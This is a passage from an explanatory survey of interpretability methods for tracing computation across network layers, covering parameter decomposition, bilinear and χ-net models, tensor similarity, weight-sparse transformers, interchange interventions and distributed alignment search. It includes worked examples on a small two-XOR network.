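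The disagreement is partly about what a decomposition should do. The reader wanted to see what happens to each feature, while SPD is designed to find weights that the network uses separately. If one part contains a whole matrix and is needed for every input, the matrix is as hard to read as before.

The researcher conceded that the toy networks were a poorer test than the team had hoped, and that none of the paper's examples directly showed SPD splitting a square matrix into more parts than it has rows. Later results on a language model partly answer the objection, because most of the parts found in that model matter only on some inputs.

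### A small language model

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but training used only about 10,000. On average, each token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%.

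This table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents present and without the remainder. The last column gives the point in training when the original model predicted text equally well.

| Subcomponents present | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
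| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only subcomponents with importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on average. This increase is moderate, but it undoes most of the improvement from the later stages of training.

The decomposition also fails the stricter test if the search for damaging masks goes on long enough. The change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence (0 when two sets of probabilities are identical), was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can completely change the output. Braun and colleagues want more robustness but do not know how much is enough. They do not want perfect robustness, because an unlimited search could exploit random interference between parts that are otherwise correct.

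They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. At equal sparsity, VPD increased the loss less than either separate or cross-layer transcoders, under all three ways of counting active parts. But VPD, unlike ordinary transcoders, trains on the model's final output. When the researchers gave the methods the same training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it held up better than the transcoders on an objective other than the one used in training.

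VPD's subcomponents were about as interpretable as the features of transcoders trained layer by layer, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. In the test, a language model received several texts that activated a subcomponent or feature and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out.

VPD's advantage over transcoders is clearer when both have more capacity. Larger transcoders tend to divide broad features into narrower ones. VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when researchers halved, doubled or quadrupled the maximum. Its subcomponents must add up to fixed weights and be removable in any combination, which makes it harder to split them into narrower ones.

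### Tracing one prediction and editing another

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, the researchers kept the subcomponents needed for this prediction under random and worst-case masks, which left 150. They drew a graph of the estimated direct influences between them, and two paths stood out:

- The first MLP layer responds to "princess", and the fourth attention layer carries information about femaleness to the position of "lost". Removing one subcomponent from that attention layer changes the top prediction to "his".
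- The first MLP layer responds to the verb "lost" and influences a subcomponent in the third MLP layer, which leads to another that promotes pronouns.

The second path connects two MLP layers, so it describes the kind of hidden connection that a weight matrix does not explain by itself. But the two paths only summarise the graph. Without testing random or worst-case masks, the researchers needed only six subcomponents to give "her" a probability of 0.895. Under worst-case masks, that probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the graph of 150 subcomponents. The six subcomponents promote "her" but do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

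A similar test on another prompt shows how a small graph can mislead. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output subcomponents of the second attention layer from the original model reduced this to 0.015. When only the important subcomponents in the graph were kept, the same removal left the probability at about 1, which would wrongly suggest that the layer did not matter.

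Each connection's strength applies only to one prompt, because it is the product of the earlier subcomponent's activation, its importance, and the rate at which the later subcomponent responds. The graphs also leave out how subcomponents combine inside the nonlinear functions, so we cannot calculate the model's output from a graph alone. The researchers have preliminary evidence that subcomponents combine in fairly simple ways in the MLP layers, but have not yet worked out the rules.

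Editing the weights tests more directly whether a subcomponent matches its description. One subcomponent in the third MLP layer responds to characters such as ":" when they begin an emoticon. The researchers left its incoming weights V unchanged and edited its outgoing weights U to strongly promote the token "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA had a better balance between making the intended change and avoiding other changes. With 10 examples, LoRA did better on the text around emoticons but worse on other text.

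*Paper Summary*, by Goodfire, the company behind VPD, presents the edit as evidence of real mechanisms inside the model. The edit supports the description of this subcomponent, but the researchers say they picked the example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. In a separate hackathon project on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, performance improved when the author trained just the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Both cases concern what one subcomponent does, rather than how several layers work together.

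### Joining subcomponents into larger parts

Each SPD or VPD subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, so we have to group subcomponents from different matrices to get a part that works across layers. In the SPD experiments, the researchers could group them by inspection because they knew which functions the toy networks had learned. For example, if subcomponents in two layers both mattered only for input 42, they belonged to the same component. SPD had no general procedure for grouping subcomponents in a network whose functions are unknown.

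VPD introduced an explicit method for grouping subcomponents into components. It groups subcomponents that tend to be important at the same time if doing so shortens the overall description. One component responds to opening angle brackets and contains subcomponents from the second and third attention layers. But Braun and colleagues rarely used these groups, because the individual subcomponents were usually interpretable already. In the "princess" graph, the estimated influences link the layers, and each subcomponent still belongs to a single matrix.

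The grouping procedure compares importances only at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism that uses one matrix at "princess" and another at "lost". The researchers also did not carefully tune the setting that balances the number of groups against their complexity. Finally, the parts we need to join do not always matter at the same time. The weights into e and f, for example, belong to the same XOR, but no input needs both.

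## Can a network be designed so that its layers can be read together?

The methods in the previous sections analyze a trained network without changing it. Researchers have also changed networks before training so that their weights are easier to interpret afterwards. Some replace ReLU with multiplication, so that the layers together form a single polynomial. Others keep the usual nonlinear functions but force most of the weights to be zero, which leaves far fewer connections to interpret.

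### Multiplication instead of ReLU

In a bilinear layer, each hidden neuron has two lists of incoming weights, w and v. It computes a weighted sum with each list and multiplies the results:

activation = (w · x)(v · x)

The layer's activations are (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where x is the input, W and V are two matrices of incoming weights, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element. An output matrix then combines the activations, as in an ordinary MLP. Many current language models use a similar layer but apply a nonlinear function to either Wx or Vx before multiplying.

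If a neuron has inputs a and b, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, -1), its activation is a × (-b) = -ab. When a and b are each +1 or -1, the activation is 1 if they differ and -1 if they are equal, so one neuron can distinguish the two cases of an XOR, whereas the ReLU network needed two neurons, e and f.

We can also write the neuron as an interaction matrix, which holds one weight for each product of two inputs:

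| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | -1 |
| b | 0 | 0 |

Since ab and ba are the same, only the sum of their two entries matters. Splitting the -1 evenly between them makes the matrix symmetric without changing the activation:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | -1/2 |
| b | -1/2 | 0 |

A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue. Here, the eigenvectors are (1, -1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of 1/2, and (1, 1)/√2, with an eigenvalue of -1/2. To get the activation, we multiply the input by each eigenvector, square the result, multiply it by the eigenvalue and add everything up:

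-ab = ½((a - b)/√2)² - ½((a + b)/√2)²

Each eigenvector has one entry per input, so in an image network we can draw it as a picture. Because its response is squared, the first eigenvector responds equally when only a is true and when only b is true. A single picture can therefore represent an XOR, which the incoming weights of one ReLU neuron cannot.

The same procedure works for an output of the layer. The output's interaction matrix is the sum of the neurons' matrices, each multiplied by that neuron's weight to the output. This description leaves out the hidden neurons, so we don't have to name them, even if they are polysemantic.

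### Interpreting a single bilinear layer

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They calculated the interaction matrix for each class from the weights alone and drew its eigenvectors as images. For digits, the main eigenvector usually resembles a typical example of the digit or one of its characteristic curves. For clothing, it shows important edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

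Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 are large enough to matter. Of the four main positive eigenvectors, two detect the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, in different positions, and two detect the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors detect signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

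The researchers also tried a task with a known answer. The network had to output "true" if an image closely matched a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The trained bilinear network had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector reproduced the picture. Other researchers had already worked out the rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training data and a hint about what to look for. The eigenvector method cannot be applied to that network because the network is not bilinear.

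Another experiment shows that the network uses what the pictures contain. When the researchers trained a classifier without adding noise to the images, its eigenvectors had large weights at the edges, where digits rarely have ink. The researchers used these weights to construct, without running the network, a pattern of edge pixels that made it misclassify digits.

They measured the cost of removing the nonlinear function in small language models:

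| Comparison | Bilinear | With ReLU | With SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after the same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss after the same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

All three kinds of layer multiply two weighted sums, and many current models use one of them, SwiGLU. The largest difference, 0.016, lowers the probability of the correct token by less than 2% on average. The researchers also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its nonlinear function during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change.

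Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders to describe the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer in a language model, since these are not pixels or classes. Because the layer was bilinear, they could calculate how each pair of input features affects an output feature. For example, one output feature promotes words such as "good" and "safe". It activates when a feature for negation, such as "not", occurs together with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither input feature has much effect alone, so the connection works like an AND.

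This directly describes how features on one side of a hidden layer produce those on the other, which ordinary MLP weights do not do. But the researchers chose the example because it was clear, and the two main eigenvectors only partly reproduced the output feature's activation, with a correlation of 0.66. The description also depends on the autoencoders having found the right features.

### Adding bilinear layers

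A bilinear version of the two-XOR network needs two layers. The first computes one value for each pair of inputs, and the second multiplies them:

- p = ((a - b)/2)²
- q = ((c - d)/2)²
- i = pq

For inputs of +1 and -1, p is 1 if a differs from b and 0 otherwise, and q does the same for c and d. Substituting p and q into the last line gives i = (a - b)²(c - d)²/16. This formula holds for every input, while the ReLU version needed a separate formula for each of nine activation patterns.

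The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any of its terms. The degree is 2 after one bilinear layer and 4 after two, because the second layer multiplies two polynomials of degree 2. With L layers, it can reach 2^L. If every layer also receives a constant input of 1, the polynomial can contain terms of lower degree.

A single formula is not always a short description. The formula for i has nine terms when multiplied out. For ten pairs of inputs, it has 3^10 = 59,049 terms, as many as the ReLU version has activation patterns. We still have to recognise the intermediate values to get the short description, "all ten pairs differ".

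*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) extends the eigenvector method to several layers by working backwards. The researchers find the eigenvectors of the last layer for a chosen output, treat each one as an output of the layer before, and repeat. In a two-layer digit classifier, this gave recognisable strokes. For the digit 6, some eigenvectors with sharp lines raised the score, while others with vague shapes like a 6 lowered it. The researchers suggest the second kind helps reject digits that only resemble a 6.

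The number of eigenvectors grows quickly with depth. Their network represented each image by 300 numbers between layers, so each output can have 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, 90,000 in the layer before it and 27 million in the layer before that. Most may be negligible, but the researchers do not expect the method to scale to large models without improvements.

In the bilinear two-XOR network, the last layer's eigenvectors are p - q and p + q. Tracing p - q back to the inputs gives a - b and c - d. When we trace p + q back, a - b and c - d have equal eigenvalues, so any two perpendicular mixtures of them are equally valid eigenvectors. The method would therefore list the two XORs twice, once separately and once possibly mixed together.

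### Simplifying all the layers together

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduced the χ-net, a stack of bilinear layers between an embedding matrix at the input and an output matrix. Each layer multiplies two copies of what it receives, so we can draw a three-layer χ-net as a tree with eight copies of the input at the bottom. If we vary one copy and hold the other seven fixed, the output changes linearly, so we can apply linear algebra to the whole tree instead of one layer at a time.

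Their algorithm, ODT, looks for the hidden directions that matter most to the final output:

1. Orthogonalisation works from the inputs up. It writes each layer's weights as a product RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have a length of 1. The layer keeps Q, while R moves into the next layer and acts on both copies of its input. The last R moves into the output matrix. The network still computes the same function, but differences in scale no longer hide in the earlier layers.
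2. Diagonalisation works from the outputs down. If U is the output matrix, the algorithm calculates G = UᵀU. Each eigenvector of G is a direction in the last hidden layer, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the outputs depend on it. The algorithm then carries G backwards through each layer to find the important directions there, and rewrites the network in terms of them.
3. Truncation removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

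For example, suppose a network has one output, which reads two hidden values with weights of 3 and 4. The rows of G are then (9, 12) and (12, 16), and its eigenvalues are 25 and 0. Only the component of the hidden values along (3, 4)/5 affects the output, so we can remove the perpendicular direction, (4, -3)/5.

The error that truncation causes in the weights can be bounded. The tree for L layers has 2^(L+1) - 1 places where directions can be removed, or 15 for three layers. If the relative loss in the squared size of G is at most ε²/15 at each level, the relative error in the weights of the whole three-layer network is at most ε. Dooms and colleagues have not yet derived a similar bound for the loss in performance. The running time grows with the fourth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it 16 times as long, but memory usually runs out first.

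### A three-layer network for house numbers

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a χ-net with three bilinear layers and 256 hidden dimensions. The network recognised digits in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset with about 85% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop.

The next table gives each stage's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of non-negligible directions.

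| Stage | ODT | Each layer separately |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 2.1 | 83.4 |
| After the first bilinear layer | 3.3 | 165.9 |
| After the second bilinear layer | 13.3 | 100.5 |
| After the third bilinear layer | 5.7 | 229.2 |

The last column is for singular value decomposition, a standard method, applied to one layer at a time. It finds many directions in which a layer acts strongly but does not determine whether later layers use them. ODT does determine this, and it shows that very few of the directions matter.

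This network was easy to interpret because its first two bilinear layers mostly just added up earlier values. About 90% of the size of their interaction matrices came from multiplication by the constant 1, which is a linear operation. The researchers could therefore treat these layers as linear and trace the main eigenvector for each digit in the third layer back to the pixels, which gave recognisable pictures of the digits. This method resembles the use of expanded weights, but it is safer here because it ignores little nonlinear behaviour.

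This kind of tracing would fail for the bilinear two-XOR network. Its first layer computes only squares and has no constant interactions, so it has no linear part to follow, and every input would appear to have no effect. The χ-net's success on SVHN is therefore better evidence that ODT can discover when layers are nearly linear than that it can explain several nonlinear steps in a row.

Accuracy at different depths suggests that the task did not require many such steps:

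| Hidden layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23% accuracy. Adding one nonlinear layer made the model much more accurate, but three more improved the χ-net by only 2.7 percentage points. The χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate than the three-layer χ-net. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain complex interactions between layers that will be harder to interpret.

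Even in this network, individual predictions could be complicated. For one image of a 3 that looked somewhat like a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect supported 9. The network still chose 3, because many features with smaller effects lowered the score for 9.

### Comparing networks by their weights

Because a bilinear network computes a polynomial, we can check whether two such networks compute the same function even if their weights look different. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, proposed a measure for this called tensor similarity. For two networks A and B, it is

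E[A(x) · B(x)] / √(E[‖A(x)‖²] × E[‖B(x)‖²])

where E is the average over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The result lies between -1 and 1, and it is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. Reordering or rescaling the hidden neurons makes no difference.

The researchers calculate this average from the weights, without sampling any inputs. Writing out the whole polynomial would be impractical. With 784 pixels and a constant as inputs, a two-layer network has 785⁴ (about 380 billion) possible products of four inputs for each output, counting different orders separately. The researchers instead compare the first layers, use the result to compare the second layers, and so on.

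Tensor similarity depends on the choice of random inputs. The formulas ((a - b)/2)² and (1 - ab)/2 both compute a XOR b correctly for inputs of +1 and -1, but their tensor similarity is only 0.82 because they give different results for other numbers. This sensitivity is useful for finding hidden behaviour, but a low score can also reflect differences on inputs that never occur in practice.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. This backdoor worked 96% of the time but had little visible effect on normal images. The researchers compared versions of the network saved before they added the backdoor with versions saved after. The score below is the average similarity within each of these two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means a clearer separation.

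| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond separated the groups best, but this test requires knowing about the diamond in advance. Tensor similarity did not require that knowledge, and it also identified the affected digit. In another experiment, tensor similarity showed when a classifier forgot the digit 9 after training continued without examples of it.

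The image experiments used only one bilinear layer. The researchers also compared 101 saved versions of a language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Tensor similarity revealed distinct stages of training, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest versions from the rest. None of these experiments tests a comparison across several MLP layers. The researchers acknowledge that they have more thoroughly demonstrated detecting changes than finding the components responsible.

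Two networks can have a tensor similarity of 1 and still compute their outputs in different steps. The first layer of the bilinear two-XOR network could compute r = (a - b)(c - d)/4 instead of p and q, and the second layer could square it. The result is again (a - b)²(c - d)²/16, so this network agrees with the original on every input and their tensor similarity is 1. But the new network never computes either XOR separately. To tell the two networks apart, we would have to compare their first layers on their own.

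### Training with few connections

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the shared list. This makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They start by keeping all the weights and gradually reduce the number, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. They also limit how many activations can be nonzero, usually to about 1 in 4 at each point.

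The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task while everything else in the model stayed fixed at its average activation. One task was to decide whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on that task, so the model depended on the circuit.

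The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. (A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the shared list.) It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

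This circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between the main components and the rest of the model. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the circuit does not fully describe them.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. One attention layer averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's ability to perform the task it came from.

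The third circuit that the researchers explained by hand uses two attention layers to track whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. As the researchers describe them, none of the three circuits passes information from one MLP layer to another. The circuits show that sparse weights can make individual connections readable, but they give little evidence about chains of MLP layers.

### The cost of sparse weights

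Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are designed to multiply full matrices, so they gain little from zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. Gao and colleagues do not expect these models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But the researchers struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the models they trained, some concepts in more complex tasks were still spread over several nodes.

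They also tried to explain an existing ordinary model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other before each attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and the sparse model, like a transcoder, may not follow the same steps as the ordinary model.

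### Interpreting individual weights

Researchers built two tools for exploring OpenAI's sparse model in 2026. One, described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), is a viewer on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. It shows which places in the shared list a chosen MLP neuron reads from and writes to, and which other MLP neurons use the same places. Each neuron has automatically generated labels, with separate labels for positive and negative activations. Users can follow connections between MLP layers this way, although the developers warn that they have not fully validated the tool.

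The other tool, Weightpedia, catalogues individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a study by the tool's creators. They set one MLP weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to describe what those places have in common. The description is a short program that predicts, for each token, whether the weight matters.

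To test a description, they restore the weight only where the program marks it as important and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then they restore it only in the other places. A description passes if the first change repairs at least 75% of the damage, the second repairs at most 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of the text. Without the last condition, a description that covered all of the text would pass.

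Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it in the described places reduces this increase to 0.002, the restoration repairs 80% of the damage. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, that restoration repairs 10%, so the description passes.

The table shows how many nonzero weights had a description that passed when tested on new text. The stricter test used ten separate samples and required a reliably high average score.

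| Model | Weights | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code model | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Ordinary | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Ordinary | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. Sparse weights were still much easier to describe. The two story models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed the stricter test, but most nonzero weights did not.

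Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that knowing when a weight matters is only part of understanding it. In the original two-XOR network, removing the weight from a to e changes the answer only when a is true, b is false and c differs from d. Removing the weight from b to e changes the answer in the same cases. The two weights would therefore get the same description, although they connect different inputs to e and have opposite signs. The description would also mention c and d, which are not connected to e.

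## How can a proposed path through the layers be tested?

The two-XOR network and the one-hidden-layer alternative give the same answer for all sixteen inputs, so we can't tell from their answers which one computes the two XORs as separate steps. A shallow computation can often imitate a deep one, as the cross-layer transcoder did when it skipped the second hidden layer, so we have to examine the middle layers themselves to test a claim about them.

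He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built an extreme case from two small networks of noisy units, one in which the units form loops and one in which the signal passes along a chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give exactly the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

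Recordings show what a layer contains, but not whether later layers use it. To find that out, we have to change the activations.

### Exchanging activations between two inputs

Instead of ablating a neuron, an interchange test gives it the value it has on another real input. The test starts from a proposed account, written as a small algorithm with named variables. For the two-XOR network, the account is:

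- P: a differs from b
- Q: c differs from d
- answer: P and Q

We assign P to neurons e and f, and Q to neurons g and h. To test P, we choose a base input and a source input, run the network on the base, and replace the values of e and f with the values they take on the source. If the assignment is right, the network should give the answer that follows from the source's value of P and the base's value of Q.

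Let the base be (1, 1, 1, -1) and the source (1, -1, 1, 1). The network outputs false for both, because a equals b in the base and c equals d in the source.

| | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with e and f from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the exchange, the answer is true. The account predicts this, since P is true in the source and Q is true in the base.

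Researchers call the exchange an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of exchanges in which the network's answer matches the prediction. If every answer matches, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The two-XOR network has 256 pairs of base and source inputs, and its IIA for P is 100%, because e + f is always 1 when P is true and 0 when it is false.

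The alternative network fails the interchange test with the same base and source. Its four hidden neurons are all off for both inputs, so exchanging any of them leaves the answer false. The test can therefore distinguish two networks that always give the same answers.

An IIA below 100% is harder to judge. If we assign P to neuron e alone and count any positive value of i as true, the IIA of the two-XOR network is still 81%. But exchanging nothing would give 75%, because most of the answers are false. So an IIA has to be compared with the scores from a wrong account or from no exchange.

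### Variables spread over several neurons

In a trained network, we rarely know which neurons to exchange, and a variable may not belong to particular neurons at all. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a linear network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 and 1:

- h1 = 0.94p - 0.34q
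- h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
- the answer is true if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8

Suppose we assign p to h1. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the account predicts true after the exchange. But h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small for the output to be true, so the account seems to be wrong.

The weights of this network rotate the pair (p, q) by 20°. If we rotate the hidden values back, exchange the first coordinate and rotate again, the hidden values become (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88, so the answer is true, as predicted. The network does keep p and q separate, but each is a combination of the two neurons.

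Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. If h_base and h_source are the activations of a layer on the two inputs, the exchanged activations are

h_new = Rᵀ(K R h_source + (I - K) R h_base)

R is the rotation and Rᵀ reverses it. K keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, while I - K does the opposite. DAS puts h_new into the network, compares the output with the account's prediction, and adjusts R to reduce the difference, leaving the network's weights fixed. Researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, that learns the number of coordinates too.

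Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, each represented by a list of random numbers. The answer is true if w equals x and y equals z, or if w differs from x and y differs from z. They trained an MLP with three hidden layers that solved the task perfectly, even for objects it had not seen in training.

The table gives the IIA for each hidden layer, where chance is 50%. The DAS results are for 16 neurons per layer and the largest number of exchanged coordinates.

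| Account | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | DAS | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Both equalities | Best groups of neurons found | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Left equality only | DAS | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | DAS | 52% | 53% | 51% |

The first layer seems to compute both equalities but to represent them across combinations of neurons, which a search through neuron groups misses. Scores may be low in later layers because the network has already begun to combine the equalities into the answer. The figures are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

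Even a perfect score can leave unclear what a variable represents. In the MLP, the researchers tried to extract the first object's identity from the variable for left equality but did no better than chance, so the variable seems to represent the relation itself. They also studied a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One variable appeared to represent whether a word such as "taxi" implies another such as "car", with an IIA of 100%. But it split almost perfectly into two parts that each identified one of the words, so the network could compute the relation later.

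They also tested DAS on networks with random weights, which cannot do the equality task. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because DAS had many more random combinations to search.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

When a proposed path passes a test, other explanations may pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs small enough for the possible explanations to be enumerated. Their main example computes the XOR of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

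They first listed the circuits, meaning the parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is deleted. For each circuit, they worked up from the inputs and listed the logic gates each neuron could represent. They found 85 circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

They then started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which have different intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms, but both fitted the network, and they found 159 ways to match them to it.

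The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number, starting from circuits | Median number, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

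The totals exaggerate the disagreement because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. A network may also compute the same thing in two places, in which case both locations are correct. The criterion for circuits is also weak, because a circuit only has to work when the rest of the network is deleted, whereas adversarial ablation also tests it with harmful combinations of the other parts. But the weak criterion does not explain the 159 matches, which all passed the interchange test.

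This kind of ambiguity can arise in the two-XOR network. Since e and f are never on together, we could say that the network computes "e or f" or "exactly one of e and f". We can't distinguish these descriptions by exchanging e and f as a pair. If we take e and f from different sources, both can be 1. With g = 1 and h = 0, i is then 2, which fits "e or f". But with g and h both 0, i is 1, although both descriptions predict false because c equals d.

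Both descriptions fail this stricter test, because neuron i adds up four activations regardless of which pair they come from. But no real input turns on both e and f, so the failure matters only if we want to explain the network in every state we could force it into, not just on its real inputs.

Larger models appear to have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found evidence of multiple circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

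### Can any algorithm be matched to any network?

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network perfectly, under five conditions:

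- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activations in each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the exchange, and set the activations so that the network produces that output, so the map itself does the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

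The two-XOR network does not meet the second condition, because its sixteen inputs produce only nine different sets of first-layer activations. The alternative network loses even more information, so no map could have helped it pass the earlier test. But the researchers proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the condition, if we ignore computer rounding.

They repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with different kinds of map. With linear maps, the scores for the equalities again fell in deeper layers, but with nonlinear maps they were close to perfect in all three layers. So the earlier finding that the equalities are in the first layer holds only for linear maps, and later layers still contain the information needed to reconstruct them.

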